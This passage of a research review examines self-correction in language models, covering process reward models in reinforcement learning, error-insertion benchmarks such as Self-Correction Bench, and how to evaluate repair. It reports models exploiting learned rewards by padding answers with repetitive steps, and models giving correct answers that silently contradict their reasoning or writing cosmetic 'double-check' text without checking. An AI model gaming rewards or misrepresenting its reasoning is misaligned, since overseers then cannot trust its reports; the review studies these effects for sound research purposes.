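Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two process reward models that score steps. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the answers became long and repetitive. If every acceptable step earns something and the rewards are added up, an answer with twenty steps earns more than one with ten, even if the extra ten are repeats. With Zhang and colleagues' own formula, an extra step can't earn more than zero, which may be why training with it stayed stable.

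Zhang and colleagues also report that their model wrote more phrases such as "let's check" as its accuracy improved. They interpret this as self-reflection, although their method rewards a successful retraction no more than a harmless step.

### The dispute over PRMs in reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, the model being trained tends to exploit a learned reward, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes extra computing power and complicates the training. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help choose among answers or guide a search, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement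 learning.

Several later papers challenge the last objection. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with their PRM and no answer checking. The model averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% when they rewarded only correct final answers. Combining the PRM with answer checks raised the average to 49.7%. The PRM still depended on known answers, because its training data came from *Math-Shepherd*.

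Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised PRM with one trained on human labels. They trained models with PURE, which scores reasoning by roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum, so adding filler steps doesn't raise the reward. With the human-labeled PRM, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B version. With the unsupervised PRM, both models finished training with no sign of exploitation, and the smaller one scored 4 points higher on average than when it was rewarded for right answers. But a third model, Qwen2.5 7B, learned to exploit both PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues can't yet fully explain why theirs was harder to exploit.

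Gan and colleagues used the PRM's step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, since GRPO provides no training signal in that case. Otherwise, they rewarded right answers as usual. Adding a reward in the all-wrong case is promising for teaching recovery, because a good retraction in a solution that fails later would otherwise earn no credit. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

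| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.2 |
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 63.0 |
| With a PRM trained on human step labels | 59.0 |
| With a version of Zhang and colleagues' PRM | 61.1 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3 |
| With break and repair probabilities, repair fixed at zero | 63.2 |
| With break and repair probabilities | 65.4 |

Four of the seven PRMs that Gan and colleagues compared did worse than GRPO alone, and two were ahead by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The PRM with human step labels left the model scoring slightly lower than before training, even though it affected only the problems the model had failed completely. These results support DeepSeek's caution. The result for Zhang and colleagues' PRM also contradicts what Zhang and colleagues reported, although Gan and colleagues trained it on different data and used its scores differently.

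The last two rows come closest to testing whether credit for retractions helps. Adding the PRM to GRPO gained almost nothing without the repair probability and 2.4 points with it. However, that whole gain came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. The other five benchmarks changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points and fell slightly on average. AIME exams have only 15 problems each, so a few extra solutions can change the score a lot. Counting how often the two trained models retracted a real mistake would show whether the repair probability had changed their behavior.

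## Tests that tell repair from the appearance of repair

Counting real retractions is slow because someone first has to find the mistakes in a model's reasoning. Many researchers therefore insert an error into a partial solution presented as the model's own, let the model continue, and check whether it still reaches the right answer. Some training methods also start models from wrong partial solutions, but here the aim is only to test a finished model.

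The test assumes that a model treats the inserted text as its own, which seems reasonable. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that someone might have edited their reasoning, and the models mostly did little better than chance at telling whether anyone had.

### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an inserted error alone may not know enough to correct it, or may not check for it. Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish these explanations by testing each error twice. The same text appears once in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, and once in the user's message, which the model replies to. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct its own answer but doesn't apply it there.

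The errors come from three sources:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3
- 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake
- 448 wrong solutions from PRM800K, which a language model had written without being asked to make mistakes

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own errors / accuracy on the user's errors)*

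Accuracy here is the percentage of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. On the GSM8K errors, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 19.0% when the error was in its own answer and 89.5% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot is 79% because the difference of 70.5 percentage points is 79% of the higher accuracy.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Larger models didn't reliably do better. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own answers, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B corrected 55.9%. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

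Reasoning training nearly removed the blind spot in some models. Llama 3.3 70B had blind spots of 46%, 69% and 32% on the three sets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that model on reasoning traces, had blind spots of 11%, −3% and −5%. A negative value means that the model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

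The two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A user's message requires a reply, so the model has to write something about the problem. When its own answer already reads "The answer is 3.", the model can stop there, and in the published example it does. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the error's position in the conversation.

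He also measured the average difference in the model's internal state between the two versions at one layer, then subtracted it while the model processed its own error. On the GSM8K errors, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The model scored 65.2% when the error was the user's, so the conversational role seems to explain only part of the gap.

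### Adding "Wait"

Tsui then added one word after the error in the model's own answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 14 models.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | GSM8K | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's answer, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Model's answer, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's answer, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
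| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3 from 56.7% to 90.2% across the three sets, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Part of the effect may come from keeping the model from stopping. The choice of word also matters, since "But" and "However" keep the model from stopping too, yet helped less on GSM8K.

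These models could evidently correct many of the inserted errors but needed a prompt to do it. However, every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so the test doesn't penalize a model for treating every solution as wrong, and it can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change correct work.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In four common collections of ordinary answers, the median example contained none of the words he associates with correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hmm". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are also much longer, so these counts alone are weak evidence for his explanation.

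His fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces using LoRA, and its average blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Accuracy on errors in its own answers rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions, from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K and from 2.0% to 23.2% on PRM800K. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering. But its accuracy on the user's errors fell by about 10 points on two of the three sets, so part of the reduction in the blind spot on those sets did not come from better self-correction.

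*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a newer study of four open models, also found that inserted expressions of doubt helped. It concludes that the main obstacle is noticing an error while writing. The models also struggled with repair, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located.

### Errors the model made itself

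The blind-spot formula does not work for a model's natural errors, because Tsui took these from finished solutions in which the model had not corrected the error. The model's accuracy at correcting them in its own output is therefore zero by construction, and the formula would give 100% for any model that could correct even one of them in a user's message.

He therefore reported only the share of these errors that the models corrected when the user's message contained them, which was between 4.3% and 10.8%. He treated this as a minimum for the errors that a model could have caught but didn't. Even this minimum is slightly too high, because a model that solves the problem again will sometimes get it right without noticing the error.

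These low figures limit what can be concluded from the 64.5% average. When errors appeared to be the user's, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of those inserted in GSM8K but only 9.9% of its own errors from ProcessBench. The natural errors fall on harder problems, but leaving out the two hardest sets raised the 9.9% only to 12.4%.

A model's internal state may still indicate an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that ranked a correct chain of thought above a wrong one about 95% of the time. The models rated their own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. But the researchers could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors it detected.

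### Interrupting reasoning models

Reasoning models usually recover when someone disturbs reasoning that was going well, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They selected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their models had solved. They cut each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and changed it in one of seven ways:

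| Type | Change |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A correct step written by another model |
| Harmless | A paraphrase of all the reasoning so far |
| Noise | Random characters |
| Noise | A paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | A wrong step |
| Misleading | A false mathematical fact |
| Misleading | The start of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic |

The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models were close to perfect. In a separate test on the logic problems, with a wrong step 30% of the way through, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 63.4% and the other eight scored between 94% and nearly 100%. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one and the next, the smallest model fell to 45.6% and the others still scored at least 84.9%.

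Expressions of doubt became more common right after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead cut the share of doubtful sentences from the usual 15.3% to 7.6%, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. It may be, but successful continuations contained only slightly more doubt than failed ones, and the paraphrases sometimes changed the content as well as the tone. GPT-5.1 classified 7% of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones as not equivalent to the originals.

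Inserting a correct step is a useful control for inserting a wrong one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much text as in its original reasoning after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step, so the increase can't be attributed to recovery from the error. For the other eight models, reasoning grew by 9% to 32% after a wrong step and by at most 14% after a correct one.

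The share of logic problems on which the models were robust rose by less than one percentage point when "wait" was added after a wrong step. These models were already recovering from most wrong steps and often wrote "wait" on their own.

The recovery rates may be too high because some of the steps treated as wrong were apparently right. In the published example, the problem asks for a two-digit number such that writing a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets the new number equal to both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem. The choice of problems also favors recovery, since every model had already solved all of them.

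### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model repaired its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the start of a chain of thought that ended in an arithmetic error. Four reasoning models continued from there, and the researchers graded the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer.

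In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted reasoning adds 3 and 4 to get 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B continued from this error and concluded that she earns $20. It then wrote a final answer that added 3 and 4 correctly, leaving 9 eggs and earnings of $18, but it didn't mention that its reasoning had reached $20.

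The three DeepSeek models did this on most of the GSM8K problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, recovered within its reasoning 42.7% of the time.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. The models might instead ignore the reasoning and solve the problem from scratch in the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. In other variants, they made the answer begin "Based on my thinking above" or ended the reasoning right after the error. The table shows how often, in percent, a correct answer followed wrong reasoning on GSM8K.

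| Model | Standard test | Question hidden | Answer refers to reasoning | Reasoning ends at error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 20.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.1 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 77.4 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 74.0 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |

Hiding the question lowered the rates by only 7 to 15 points. This shows that recovery doesn't depend on seeing the original question, but it doesn't establish the stronger conclusion Phan and colleagues draw, that the models weren't simply ignoring the reasoning. In the published example, the faulty reasoning still gives all the facts (16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 used for baking and $2 each), so a model can solve the problem afresh without noticing that anything was wrong.

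The last column also suggests that the models solved the problems afresh instead of repairing the faulty reasoning. When the reasoning was cut off at the error, the models had almost nothing to repair, yet they answered correctly at least as often. A stricter control would hide the question and list the same facts with no calculations. If models did equally well from the list, the faulty reasoning would have contributed only the facts.

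Recovery was much rarer when the models' reasoning went wrong by itself. The models reached the right answer after wrong reasoning on fewer than 2% of all GSM8K problems, or 5% to 11% of the problems where their reasoning was wrong, depending on the model.

In one variant, the revision was clearly cosmetic. After the researchers added "Wait", the 32B model wrote "that doesn't seem right. Let me double-check", but it used the wrong total of 6 again and confirmed its answer of $20. The final answer was then correct, though the model showed no sign of checking.

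Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to count silent and open recoveries separately. After they altered a step in correct GSM8K reasoning, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time and openly corrected it 1.6% of the time. On harder reasoning tasks, the model openly corrected the error 21.7% of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time.

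The share of recoveries labeled silent rather than open ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions given to the language model that did the labeling. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them. They disagreed with the original labels mostly where the language model had counted a silent recovery as a correction. People can evidently make the distinction, so researchers should check automatic counts of self-correction against human labels.

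### A mathematical account of the gap

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a theory of the blind spot. It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. At each token, a matrix describes how a small change in the state before the token affects the state after it. The product of these matrices describes the effect over the whole passage. The product's spectral radius, *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which determines whether a disturbance would eventually grow or die out if the product were applied to it repeatedly.

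The theory makes two main predictions. A model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1, because its errors then don't fade. And a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when

*κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)*

where *κ* measures how strongly the word changes the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Petrova and Vejsiu report *ρ* values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally fine-tuned models, with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots below 10%. A measurement that predicted the blind spot without test questions would be useful, but the theory has serious problems.

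The theory assumes that an error disturbs the internal state only if the model wrote it. In Tsui's benchmark, both versions contain the same error text, and the same network processes it. The definition of *ρ* does not depend on who wrote the error, so the theory assumes the difference it is meant to explain.

The second prediction fails in the most important case. At a *ρ* of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word should trigger correction, and the prediction can't explain why "Wait" worked better than "However". In the proof, Petrova and Vejsiu also derive the opposite condition, that *κ* must be below the threshold. To check the prediction against the "Wait" result, they use a *ρ* of 0.95, but under their first prediction there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

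The reported data don't settle the matter either. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four language models before any correction, but the separate figures for those models average about 36%. The reported 3.2% difference between predicted and measured rates comes from a line fitted to the measurements, and the theory itself predicts only whether a blind spot exists. The paper also counts DeepSeek-R1-Distill as evidence that reinforcement learning lowers *ρ*, although DeepSeek produced that model by supervised fine-tuning.

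### What a convincing evaluation needs

An evaluation should include natural errors as well as inserted ones. Inserted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are and can give the same ones to every model. But a model that corrects inserted errors may do worse on natural ones, as Wu and colleagues found. The natural errors should come from the trained model's successful solutions as well as its failed ones, since failed solutions leave out every mistake that the model went on to repair. Researchers can then cut each solution just after the error and sample several continuations, because a model that always picked the most probable token would tend to repeat what it wrote the first time.

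The results should include both the share of answers that change from wrong to right and the share that change from right to wrong, because the net gain can rise either when the model fixes more wrong answers or when it spoils fewer right ones. They should also include the fix rate, which is the fraction of initially wrong answers that the model corrects. A model with better first answers has fewer errors left to repair, so its wrong-to-right share can fall even if it repairs errors just as well.

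Comparing models by fix rate, the share of their errors they correct, can also mislead when the models make different errors. In Li's tests, two weaker models had fix rates 1.6 to 1.7 times that of a stronger one, and Li suggests that the stronger model's errors were harder to correct. Researchers can reduce this problem by also asking the model to correct the same set of wrong solutions before and after training.

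Revision should also beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation, because extra text gives a model another chance to solve the problem. The comparison should use the problems the model first got wrong. If a fresh attempt of the same length solves 30% of them, a 30% fix rate is no evidence that the model learned anything from its first attempt.

Finally, the test should include correct solutions, and the prompt should not reveal which ones are correct. Without correct solutions, a model that rejects everything looks like an excellent critic. When Phan and colleagues adjusted models' internal states to make them more critical, the models found more errors, but Qwen3 4B also rejected correct solutions more often. When most of a model's first answers are right, even a low rate of needless changes can cancel a large improvement in repair.
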